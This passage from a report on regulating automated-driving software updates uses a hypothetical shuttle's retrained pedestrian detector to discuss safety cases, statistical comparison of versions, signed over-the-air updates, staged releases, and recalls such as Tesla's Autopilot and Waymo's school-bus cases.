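The definitions in the 2022 text help with several of the problems the shuttle raises. "Operational safety" covers hazards from a system that works as built but isn't good enough, such as missed detections. It therefore covers a detector that overlooks wheelchair users, whereas Regulation 155 probably doesn't. The manufacturer's documents must also show that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, meaning for as long as it is available on the vehicle.

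The EU text defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar transport services and situations. The UN's standard of a competent and careful driver is probably harder to meet, because manually driven vehicles include those with tired and distracted drivers.

The EU definitions exclude choosing destinations and waypoints from the driving task, so the route service performs none of that task. But the application for approval must describe functions outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, and must also cover maps. A new route server could make that description out of date, and a route along a busier road could weaken claims about the shuttle's driving.

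China's representative told the UN working party that China's GB 44721 draws on the draft Global Technical Regulation but has additional and more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a level 4 system, which needs no human to take over, must begin an emergency stop by aiming for a safe area, the roadside or its own lane, depending on how severe the failure is. It must also switch on its hazard lights. After an update, engineers can repeat the manoeuvre and check whether the shuttle still does this. Manufacturers of new types must comply from July 2027 and must also follow China's separate rules on updates.

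### Finding the claims that a change affects

Suppose the supplier delivers the retrained detector, which should miss fewer people in wheelchairs. The shuttle's safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and testing them all again would take months. The engineers need to find those that depend on the detector, whether directly or through another part of the system. Part of their list might look like this:

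| Claim | Does the old evidence still apply? | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects pedestrians in time to stop | No | Compare both versions on recorded scenes, then test on a track |
| It rarely brakes for objects that aren't people | No | Count false stops again |
| It stops safely if one camera fails | Doubtful, because the new network may react differently to a missing image | Repeat the fault tests |
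| Each result reaches the planner within 100 milliseconds | Probably, if the network's structure is the same | Measure a sample |
| The brakes slow the shuttle at 3 metres per second squared | Yes | None |
| The shuttle refuses routes outside its approved area | Yes | None |

Engineers are most likely to overlook the camera claim because its title doesn't mention pedestrians. If they record the software version and settings behind each claim's evidence, they can search for the old detector's version number and find every test that used it.

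Two technical documents from ISO, the international standards body, give this work more structure. One of them, ISO/TS 5083, covers the ADS as a whole. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) sets out that document's approach to change, which is to assess the effect on safety, performance and compliance, verify and validate the system again, control the configuration and update the safety case. ISO/TS 5083 exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development when ISO published it, according to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*. A manufacturer with an older shuttle could still use the method.

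ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI inside the vehicle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that the specification gives datasets their own life cycle, from requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance. The specification also calls for a safety analysis of the AI system, which can lead to new requirements for data, design and testing.

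One suitable method is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a harmful event to its possible causes. If the detector misses a wheelchair user, the causes might include too few wheelchairs in the training images, labels that mark only the person's head, or a confidence threshold that is too high. The manufacturer could then require at least 5,000 training images of wheelchair users and a second check of the labels. An ordinary test report would show that the old detector missed wheelchair users, but it wouldn't identify the labelling firm's work as a possible cause.

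### Choosing the tests

The EU definitions divide test scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. For the shuttle, a nominal scenario is a visitor crossing in front of the hospital in daylight. A critical scenario is the same visitor crossing in heavy rain or against a low sun. In a failure scenario, a camera stops working as the visitor steps out. An annex to the draft UN regulation describes the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, which engineers can use to find cases they have forgotten (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)).

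Testing the detector alone is not enough. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025) describes a collision in which a robotaxi severely injured a pedestrian although its perception system had detected both the pedestrian and the vehicle alongside. The investigation found no hardware or software failure. The technical problems included a weak response to a nearby incident and an inaccurate model of the surroundings after the crash. The robotaxi would have passed a test that checked only for detection. The shuttle's tests should therefore continue until it has stopped safely, and some should continue after a collision.

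The manufacturer should keep part of its test collection away from the supplier. If the supplier trains on the scenes the last version failed, the next version will do well on those scenes even if it is no better at recognising similar people elsewhere.

### Comparing the old and new versions

The fairest comparison runs both versions on the same scenes, with the same settings and processor. Suppose the manufacturer has 10,000 recordings of people in the shuttle's path. The figures here are invented:

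| People in the scene | Scenes | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 8,000 | 80 (1.0%) | 60 (0.8%) |
| Children | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) | 22 (2.2%) |
| Wheelchair users | 500 | 60 (12.0%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| People on crutches | 500 | 10 (2.0%) | 28 (5.6%) |
| All | 10,000 | 170 (1.7%) | 125 (1.3%) |

The new detector misses about a quarter fewer people overall and far fewer people in wheelchairs, but it misses nearly three times as many people on crutches. A report that gave only the bottom row would show the overall improvement and omit the worse result for people on crutches.

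The engineers should next check whether the difference for people on crutches could be chance. Both versions missed six of the 500 people on crutches, so those scenes don't show which version is better. Only the old version missed another four, and only the new version missed another 22. If the two were equally good, each of those 26 disagreements would be equally likely to go against either version, and the probability of 22 or more going against the new one would be about 1 in 3,700. The engineers can therefore be confident that the detector has become worse at detecting people on crutches. The two extra misses among children could easily be chance.

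If the engineers test 40 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two will appear to get worse even if nothing has changed. They can set a stricter limit for each group or repeat the test on fresh recordings. In small groups, a real decline can go undetected. With only 50 scenes of people on crutches, the expected misses would have been one before the change and about three after it, and nobody would have noticed the difference.

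The experiments on faster and compressed driving models show similar trade-offs. The accelerated model in *FlashDrive* collided less often but spent more time in the wrong lane. The 8-bit network failed only the stages that involved stopping. A manufacturer that averaged all five stages would have reported a score of 60% and missed this pattern.

### Checking the simulator

Recorded scenes can show whether the detector recognises someone, but the people in them can't react to the shuttle. To test those reactions, the manufacturer needs simulation, but a simulator can be wrong about what changed.

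Suppose engineers measure how far away each detector first recognises a dummy on crutches:

| Detector | In simulation | On the track |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30 metres | 29 metres |
| New version | 34 metres | 27 metres |

The simulator was accurate to within a metre for the old detector, but it is seven metres too optimistic for the new one and predicts an improvement where the track tests show a loss. The new network may have come to depend on fine textures that the simulator renders too cleanly. Evidence that the simulator suited the old detector therefore doesn't show that it suits the new one, and the manufacturer should repeat a sample of the comparison between simulator and track for every retrained network.

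GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal, made two weeks before the June vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the shuttle, the manufacturer might record that the simulator is reliable for braking and vehicle movement but not for recognising people with walking aids.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, called the draft's simulation rules "extremely prescriptive" because they extend in places to the qualifications of individual staff. The group has a point, since a qualified engineer can still build a misleading simulator, and the measurements in the table are better evidence than staff qualifications. But a large part of the safety case may depend on simulated results, so some detailed rules on how manufacturers check those results are justified.

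Track tests are too slow for the manufacturer to repeat 10,000 scenes, so it can use the track mainly for scenes in which the two versions behave differently and those where the simulator is weakest. The purpose of driving on public roads is then to find situations that nobody thought to test.

### Why road miles are not enough

Crashes are rare, so counting them after releasing a new version takes a very long time to show whether a higher count means the version is more dangerous or is just due to chance.

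Suppose the old version has 1 crash per million miles, and the manufacturer wants to detect a rise to 1.2. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate really has risen to 1.2. If crashes happen independently, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. The required distance in millions of miles is then approximately:

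n = (a√r₀ + b√r₁)² ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the old crash rate and r₁ the higher rate the manufacturer wants to detect. The value of a is 1.645, which corresponds to the one-sided 5% error rate, and b is 0.842, which corresponds to 80% power. With the numbers filled in:

n = (1.645 × 1 + 0.842 × 1.095)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 165

So the test needs about 165 million miles. Over that distance the manufacturer would expect 165 crashes at the old rate and 198 at the new one, and it would flag an increase if it counted more than about 186 crashes.

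If each of the 40 shuttles drives 100 miles a day, the fleet covers 1.46 million miles a year. The table shows how long it would need to detect rises of different sizes:

| Crashes per million miles after the update | Miles needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 639 million | 438 years |
| 1.2 | 165 million | 113 years |
| 1.5 | 29 million | 20 years |
| 2.0 | 8 million | 5½ years |

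The figure in the last row is slightly too low, because the formula is less accurate when there are few crashes. The other figures are too low unless the manufacturer knows the old crash rate exactly. If it had to estimate that rate from the old version's driving, detecting a rise to 1.2 would take about 340 million miles with each version. The distances grow in proportion for rarer events. If serious injuries occur once per 100 million miles, detecting a 20% rise takes 16.5 billion miles, even when the old rate is known exactly.

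Frequent updates make the problem worse, because the count of miles starts again with every new version. If the manufacturer released an update every two weeks, the fleet would drive about 56,000 miles with each version. A version that doubled the crash rate would have an 89% chance of finishing its two weeks without a crash. The manufacturer could pool the miles from several versions, but only by assuming that the updates between them made no difference, which is what it is trying to show.

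Even a large fleet provides limited evidence. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would be enough for one test of a 20% rise if the company had driven them all with the same software on similar roads.

Road data become more useful if the manufacturer counts something more common than crashes. If hard braking for a pedestrian happens once every 1,000 miles, the manufacturer could detect a 20% rise across the fleet in about six weeks. But the measure must be related to real danger. In October 2026, the European Commission told the UN's ADS group about a test on SHRP2, a large American collection of recorded human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results are encouraging for human drivers, but an ADS may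 crash in different ways. A vehicle that fails to detect a person on crutches won't brake hard for them, so fewer hard stops could mean that detection has become worse.

Draft UN guidance distinguishes indicators for the vehicle from indicators for the management system (GlobalAutoRegs). For the shuttle, a vehicle indicator could be how far away it recognises pedestrians, and a management system indicator could be how many days the company takes to act on a report.

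The definition of a reportable event also affects the statistics. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft's injury threshold could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, and that an automated vehicle can need towing because of a minor sensor fault. Individually, such events are poor evidence of danger, but a wider definition produces larger numbers sooner. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles driven with the ADS engaged as well. It is right, because an authority can't calculate a crash rate from the number of crashes alone.

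### Making and recording the decision

The manufacturer now has to decide whether to replace the old detector with one that is much better at detecting wheelchair users but worse at detecting people on crutches. If both groups are equally common outside the hospital, keeping the old version would mean missing more people overall, since it misses 70 of the 1,000 people in the recordings and the new one misses 43.

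Lowering the speed to 20 kilometres an hour would cut the braking distance from 11.6 metres to about 5.1, which helps if the new detector detects people late but not if it never detects them. Running both detectors and braking if either one detects a person might be a better temporary solution. Only the six people on crutches whom both versions missed would then go undetected. The shuttle would make more unnecessary stops, and its processor would have to run two networks fast enough, so the manufacturer would need to test the combination as a new version.

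Whatever it chooses, the record should allow someone who wasn't there to follow the decision. It should contain:

- the exact versions and settings compared, including the conversion of the network
- the claims the engineers reopened, and their reasons for leaving the others alone
- the result for each scene and each group of people, with the averages
- the limits of the simulator and the track measurements that support it
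- every known loss of performance, who accepted it and why
- the results in service that would make the manufacturer withdraw the version.

The last item is easiest to write honestly before release, when nobody has a reason to excuse a month of poor results. It also helps the manufacturer decide how many shuttles should receive the update first.

### How far to trust the manufacturer's argument

There are good reasons to let the manufacturer make the case that its system is still safe. It knows the system better than any authority, and a fixed set of tests can't cover every design or every road. Engineers can also tune a system to pass a published test, as they can train a detector on known scenes. AAMVA (2026), the association of American vehicle administrators, supported the draft's focus on performance instead of prescriptive rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation adds that outside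 testers may lack the technical capacity to judge an ADS across complex situations.

The objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer chooses the claims, the scenes and the measure of success, and loses money if the system is not found safe. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent evaluates them. The risk is greatest under American self-certification, but it also exists under type approval. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. An authority could therefore have a clear rule but no agreed way to check whether the shuttle follows it.

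Both organisations find the human benchmark too vague. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria so that NHTSA can hold companies to the standard, and the Alliance wants them so that companies can tell whether they comply. The Alliance also complains that the draft doesn't define how much validation is sufficient. This criticism is fair, but it weakens the industry's case for being left to judge for itself, because without a threshold the company decides when to stop testing.

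For updates, the best compromise is to let the manufacturer write the safety argument and give the authority the means to test it. The authority could keep a few hundred scenes that no manufacturer or supplier has seen and run each important new version on them. It could then discover that the shuttle no longer detects people on crutches, for example, without understanding the whole network. The authority would need staff, computing power and regular access to the software. Without them, it would have to rely on the manufacturer's own comparison.

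## Releasing updates and correcting defects on the road

Suppose the supplier retrains the detector, the new version recognises people on crutches as well as people in wheelchairs, and the authority extends the shuttle's approval to cover it. The manufacturer then has to get the file onto 40 shuttles without anyone replacing it on the way, and be ready to remove it later.

### Signing the update

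The manufacturer digitally signs the update file with a secret key. Each shuttle holds the matching public key and uses it to check the signature before installing anything. If the manufacturer signs everything with one key, anyone who steals that key can put any software on every shuttle.

Uptane is an open design for vehicle updates, introduced in 2017 by New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute. It uses two repositories to limit the damage a stolen key can do. The image repository lists every genuine file and its hash, and the manufacturer signs those lists with keys it keeps offline. The director repository tells each vehicle which files to install. It has to respond to vehicles at any hour, so its keys are on a connected server, where they are easier to steal. A vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both repositories give the same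 hash for it.

Each repository uses separate keys for different purposes. The root keys establish which other keys are valid. The targets keys sign the lists of files, the snapshot key signs a record of which lists are current, and the timestamp key signs a confirmation every few hours or days that this record is the latest one. The manufacturer can also give a supplier a key that is valid only for the supplier's own files.

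| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp key | Hide new updates from the shuttles, if the thief also controls their connection | The other records expire, and the shuttles then reject them |
| Director's keys | Order genuine files in a bad combination, such as the new detector with an old inference library | The shuttles refuse files that the image repository doesn't list |
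| Detector supplier's key | Sign a false detector | The director hasn't selected it, and the key can't sign braking software |
| One root key | Nothing, if the manufacturer requires signatures from two or more | The manufacturer replaces the key |

Uptane allows small processors to check only the director's list, so an attacker who steals the director's keys could install false software on them. The computer that runs the detector should therefore make the full check. Uptane also does not prevent tampering before the supplier signs the file.

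### Installing it

The shuttle should install the detector in the depot, with no passengers and enough charge to finish. Regulation 156 requires sufficient power, and the vehicle must prevent driving during an installation if that would be unsafe. If the update needs a skilled task afterwards, such as recalibrating a camera, someone qualified has to be present.

Vehicles commonly use two storage areas to recover from a failed installation. The vehicle runs from one while it writes the new software to the other, then restarts from the new copy and tests itself. If the test fails, it returns to the old copy. When an update changes two computers but succeeds on only one, both should return to the old software, because nobody has tested the old and new versions together.

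The regulation's rules on informing users were written with a driver in mind, but its definition of a user includes a fleet manager's staff. The shuttle's operator should therefore receive notice before an update and be told afterwards whether the installation worked.

### Two shuttles first

A staged release limits how many vehicles a bad update can reach. The table assumes that each shuttle drives 100 miles a day and gives the chance that a new fault will appear at least once during each stage:

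| Stage | Miles driven | Fault that occurs once in 1,000 miles | Fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 shuttles for 5 days | 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10 shuttles for 7 days | 7,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| All 40 for 7 days | 28,000 | Nearly 100% | 94% |

The first two stages will almost certainly expose the common fault, but they can easily miss the rarer one. The manufacturer can improve its chances of finding the rarer fault by choosing where and when the first shuttles drive. For example, two shuttles outside the hospital at visiting time will encounter more wheelchairs in five days than ten shuttles at night.

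The manufacturer should write the stopping rule before the release. One failure to stop for a person should halt the release immediately. For hard braking, the rule needs a limit on the number of hard stops. The old version brakes hard about once every 1,000 miles. At that rate, the manufacturer would expect seven hard stops in the second stage, and chance alone would produce 13 or more less than 3% of the time, so 13 is a reasonable limit. But if the true rate had doubled, the count would reach 13 only about 64% of the time.

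Reversing an update takes some preparation. Shuttles should reject old software, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw. The manufacturer therefore has to re-release the old detector under a new version number and check that it still works with everything else that has changed since. Reversing the update also brings back any defects it had fixed.

### When a repair is a recall

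In the United States, a manufacturer whose update repairs a safety defect must conduct a recall. Under federal law, a defect can be in performance, construction, components or materials, and it relates to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of crashes, or of death or injury in a crash. NHTSA said in 2016 that software counts as vehicle equipment. A safety defect requires a recall even if the vehicle violates no specific federal standard, and Tesla and Waymo cited none in the recall reports discussed below. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a significant number of failures, including those from foreseeable misuse, is enough to establish a defect.

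The manufacturer must report to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. NHTSA holds that the period can also start when the manufacturer should have decided. The manufacturer then has 60 days to notify owners, even if it has no repair to offer yet, and must make the repair free of charge. When Waymo reported a recall in May 2026 without a final remedy, NHTSA told it to describe the remedy later in an amended report.

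The defect triggers these duties, however the manufacturer repairs it, so an over-the-air fix is still a recall even if every vehicle receives it overnight without a garage visit.

If NHTSA doubts that a remedy works, it can open a recall query, demand data from the manufacturer, and may test repaired vehicles. The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one isn't a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA can also order a recall after investigating and giving the manufacturer a chance to respond, though manufacturers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one.

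### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged. Autosteer is a steering feature of Tesla's Autopilot that the driver must supervise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) contains Tesla's account of what followed. Tesla decided on 5 December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 cars and filed its report five working days later, on 12 December. The defect was that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars to resolve the investigation.

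The over-the-air remedy had five parts. Tesla enlarged the warnings on two models, increased its monitoring just after a driver engaged Autopilot, and made its attention checks stricter near traffic lights and signs off the highway. It suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of a stalk instead of two. With that option on, accidentally overriding the steering also turns off cruise control. The car then slows noticeably, so the driver is less likely to think Autopilot is still steering.

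NHTSA closed investigation EA22002 because of Recall 23V838 and at the same time began to examine whether the remedy worked, according to its *EA22002 Close Resume*. The investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened the new query on 25 April 2024, counted 20 crashes after the remedy.

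NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, gave more specific reasons to doubt the remedy. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the remedy. The one-pull option was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the settings of the monitoring that follows engagement. The 20 crashes don't show that the remedy failed, because the letter doesn't compare them with the miles driven. The test of the warnings is stronger evidence, though it covered only one condition.

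NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives Tesla's count of remedied cars as 1,821,966 (90%) in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,007,492 (99%) by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a garage visit usually reach far fewer vehicles. But Tesla's count measures only how many cars have the update, so a car with the one-pull option switched off still counts as remedied.

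### Waymo and the school buses

An update can also create a defect. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses. On 20 August 2025, it released an update that changed how its system predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* to NHTSA (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus, classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Only the prediction method was new, so testing it alone could have missed the problem.

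| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in incidents and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 driving systems |

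Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It owned every affected car, so it had no other owners to notify. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that authorities in Texas had asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined because it believed the fix was sufficient.

The incidents continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. In November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped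 briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's notice, adds that the agency kept the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. If that is true, a later update may have fixed a problem that the recall remedy didn't. The query should establish whether the original fix was incomplete or the later incidents had another cause.

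### Four more Waymo recalls

Waymo's recalls in 2026 relied more on restricting where the cars could drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the vehicle numbers for those two.

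| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Immediate response | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | On faster roads, a car might slow for deep water without stopping | Limits based on weather and maps, the same day | In development when Waymo filed |
| Construction zones, report dated 2 July | 3,871 | Cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving | Installed 16 to 29 June |
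| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Cars might enter a closed lane and keep driving | No freeway driving | In development when Waymo filed |
| Manual traffic control, November | 4,488 | Cars might not stay stopped for an officer's signals | Software update | Completed 6 November, before filing |

According to Waymo, the flood measures changed the weather limits and the maps but not the driving model, so the model's weights stayed the same. American recall law still applied, because it concerns how the vehicle performs.

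The recall over manual traffic direction followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A test in which the officer stays visible would not have exposed the fault.

Waymo's June construction-zone fix was meant to help its cars recognise the zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow down inside them. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on the fix.

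The June update didn't solve the problem, though incidents might have been more frequent without it. Waymo resumed freeway driving before it had much evidence that the update would work. A manufacturer should lift a restriction in stages too, with a rule for reimposing it.

### If the fault is in a supplier's part

Waymo could repair its own software, but the shuttle's manufacturer depends on other companies for repairs. US law treats a defect in a part fitted at the factory as a defect in the vehicle, so the shuttle's manufacturer is responsible for the remedy even if the detector's supplier caused the defect. If only the shuttle uses the detector, a recall report from either company satisfies the reporting duty for both. If five manufacturers use it, the supplier must report on the detector and each manufacturer must report on its own vehicles.

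The volunteers who publish the inference library almost certainly have no recall duties, because it is general-purpose code rather than vehicle equipment. The manufacturer has to repair or replace the library.

Responsibility for recalls is less clear for the route service. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include software and data "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to its capabilities. That definition applied to one investigation and doesn't make a route company responsible for recalls. Still, if the shuttle followed an instruction to drive somewhere unsafe, the manufacturer could hardly escape a recall by blaming the server.

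### European and Chinese powers

Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's framework for vehicle approval, requires a manufacturer to act immediately and to inform the authority if a vehicle poses a serious risk or doesn't conform to its approval. National authorities can require corrections, restrict sales and registrations, or order a recall. The European Commission can extend measures across the Union and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that doesn't comply.

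These powers don't exempt an urgent repair from the approval process.

China's State Administration for Market Regulation can order a recall if a manufacturer refuses to conduct one. Since November 2020, a manufacturer that corrects a defect over the air has had to file a recall plan with the agency. If the update doesn't remove the defect, or causes a new one, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles again. This rule is clearer than the American one, under which NHTSA opened its query almost a year after Waymo finished the school-bus fix. But China's industry ministry must also approve updates to automated driving, so the manufacturer has to satisfy two agencies before it can repair the detector.

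### Repairing quickly without spreading a new fault

Whether to release a repair early depends largely on how soon the manufacturer would notice that it had gone wrong. Suppose the current detector causes one dangerous event every 10,000 miles. The 40 shuttles together drive 4,000 miles a day, so two more weeks of testing would mean about 5.6 such events. Suppose also that releasing the repair now carries a 5% chance of introducing a fault that the tests would have caught, and that this fault would cause dangerous events ten times as often, or four a day.

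If the manufacturer noticed a defect within two days, the expected number of events from an early release would be 5% of eight, or 0.4, far fewer than from waiting. If noticing took 28 days, the expected number would be 5.6, the same as from waiting. Waymo took about six weeks after broadly deploying its faulty release to decide to fix it, although it was monitoring its cars throughout.

Restricting the vehicles is often better than either choice. The manufacturer can do it within hours, as Waymo did after the flood, and then has time to test the repair. Restrictions do have drawbacks. Cars that leave the freeway use streets with more pedestrians, and patients may miss appointments if the shuttle stops running. But keeping the cars away from school routes at the start and end of the day would have been a modest inconvenience compared with a fault as serious as passing a stopped school bus,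 and the January incidents make Waymo's refusal look like a mistake.

An emergency release should contain as little as possible, but developers may also be tempted to bundle other changes into it. Waymo's urgent fix included other changes to how its cars behaved around school buses. These may have been improvements, but they make it harder to determine which change failed.

### Can quiet updates hide defects?

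Critics complain that a manufacturer can repair a dangerous fault over the air without calling it a recall. NHTSA has also raised this issue, in a letter asking Tesla about two updates outside the Autopilot recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had pointed out related problems before the recall, and asked why Tesla had left these repairs out of it.

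A recall can also come long after the repair begins. Tesla started one power-steering fix on 19 October 2023 and recalled 376,241 cars on 19 February 2025, sixteen months later, according to *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, citing the recall, according to Quartz (2026).

Some updates, however, improve a feature without correcting a safety defect. Tesla's Smart Summon, which moves a parked car remotely, was involved in 159 incidents that caused minor property damage and no injuries (Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*). Tesla issued six updates, which included better detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, and NHTSA accepted them without a recall (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*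 (2026)). Requiring a recall for each update would have added six notices about minor damage to the ones that drivers need to read. It might also have encouraged Tesla to delay fixes so that it could release them together.

The complaint is still justified where the risk is serious. People outside the company know about the Smart Summon updates largely because NHTSA was already investigating. If the shuttle's manufacturer silently corrected a detector that missed wheelchair users, the shuttles would be safer, but the regulator couldn't check the repair, and another manufacturer with the same detector might not learn of the fault. Someone a shuttle had already hit might never find out why. The risk of concealment is greatest when a company owns its whole fleet, because it has no customers or independent garages to notice a change.

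## Drafting obligations for AI-controlled driving

A regulator that wants manufacturers to report silent repairs, or changes made on a server to a braking threshold, must first establish whether its existing rules entitle it to that information. A practical test is to suppose that a manufacturer refuses to provide it. If the regulator could then withhold or withdraw an approval under the current wording, it needs no new text. If the wording has two reasonable meanings, official guidance can choose between them. If the wording doesn't contain the duty, the rules need to be amended, because UN guidance can explain requirements but can't add to them.

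### Sorting the obligations

The table applies this test to the shuttle:

| Obligation | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a retrained detector before release | Existing words | Regulation 156 asks whether the old test results still cover the vehicle |
| Assess a new braking threshold sent to the vehicle | Existing words | The definition of an update includes configuration parameters |
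| Assess a new inference library or converted weights | Existing words | Both put new software on the vehicle |
| Manage security risks from the detector's supplier | Existing words | Regulation 155 names contracted suppliers |
| Watch for changes in the surroundings | Existing words, once Regulation 185 is in force | It requires monitoring in service |
| Record the settings used to convert a network | Guidance | Regulation 156 requires "relevant" parameters but doesn't list them |
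| Explain a finding that an update affects no approval | Guidance | Auditors must check the finding, but the text doesn't describe adequate evidence |
| Report test results for each group of pedestrians | Guidance | The safety case needs evidence, in no fixed form |
| Test every driving style that an operator can select | Guidance | The approval covers the whole system, but the choice of tests is open |
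| Assess changes made on a server or in staff instructions | New text | Nobody sends the vehicle an update |
| Record off-board inputs | New text | Regulation 156 covers software versions, not messages |
| List models and their training data | New text | No UN rule requires the list, and suppliers can refuse the details |
| Obtain notice of changes to hosted models | New text | The rules bind the manufacturer, not the company that runs the server |
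| Add up the effects of small updates | New text | Regulation 156 assesses updates one at a time |
| Identify everything that sets the vehicle's behaviour | New text | The RXSWIN need not change unless the approval does |

A manufacturer could still argue that a new threshold counts as an update only if it comes with a new program. Adding one sentence to the interpretation document for Regulation 156 would end that argument and take almost no effort.

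It is less clear how far guidance can go in asking manufacturers to explain a "no effect" answer. Regulation 156 doesn't require them to record their reasons, so guidance can't either, but it could warn them that auditors will normally find an unexplained answer inadequate.

Guidance is less suited to server settings, because a value that the shuttle fetches for one trip hardly fits the regulation's definition of an update. If one authority adopted guidance that an "update" includes any remote change and another didn't, the shuttle's manufacturer could seek approval from the more lenient one, because countries recognise one another's approvals.

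Guidance has the advantage of speed. GlobalAutoRegs reports that experts settled nearly 60 requests for changes to the guidance on Regulation 185 at a single meeting in July 2026. But governments are wary of letting guidance replace law. When the World Forum discussed creating its AI group in March 2025, the EU's representative stressed that the group's work should not prejudge whether countries later draft binding requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

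### The EU AI Act and vehicles

The EU's AI Act has a broader trigger for reassessment than Regulation 156. As adopted in 2024, it defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system reaches the market, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment.

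This definition doesn't require a package or new weights. If it applied to the shuttle, raising the braking threshold to 0.7 could count as a substantial modification if the shuttle then missed too many people to meet the Act's accuracy requirement. This would be true whether the threshold was stored on the vehicle or on a server.

The exception for planned changes is harder to copy safely, because a provider that writes "we may adjust thresholds as necessary" has arguably planned every threshold it later sets. The Act is stricter about systems that continue to learn. Their providers must determine the changes in advance and describe them in the technical documentation. A vehicle rule should require the same detail for every planned change.

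The Act applies to vehicles only indirectly. Annex I lists the EU's product laws in two sections, and the vehicle approval and vehicle safety regulations are in Section B. Most of the Act doesn't apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The European Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes further rules under those product laws. These requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cyber security.

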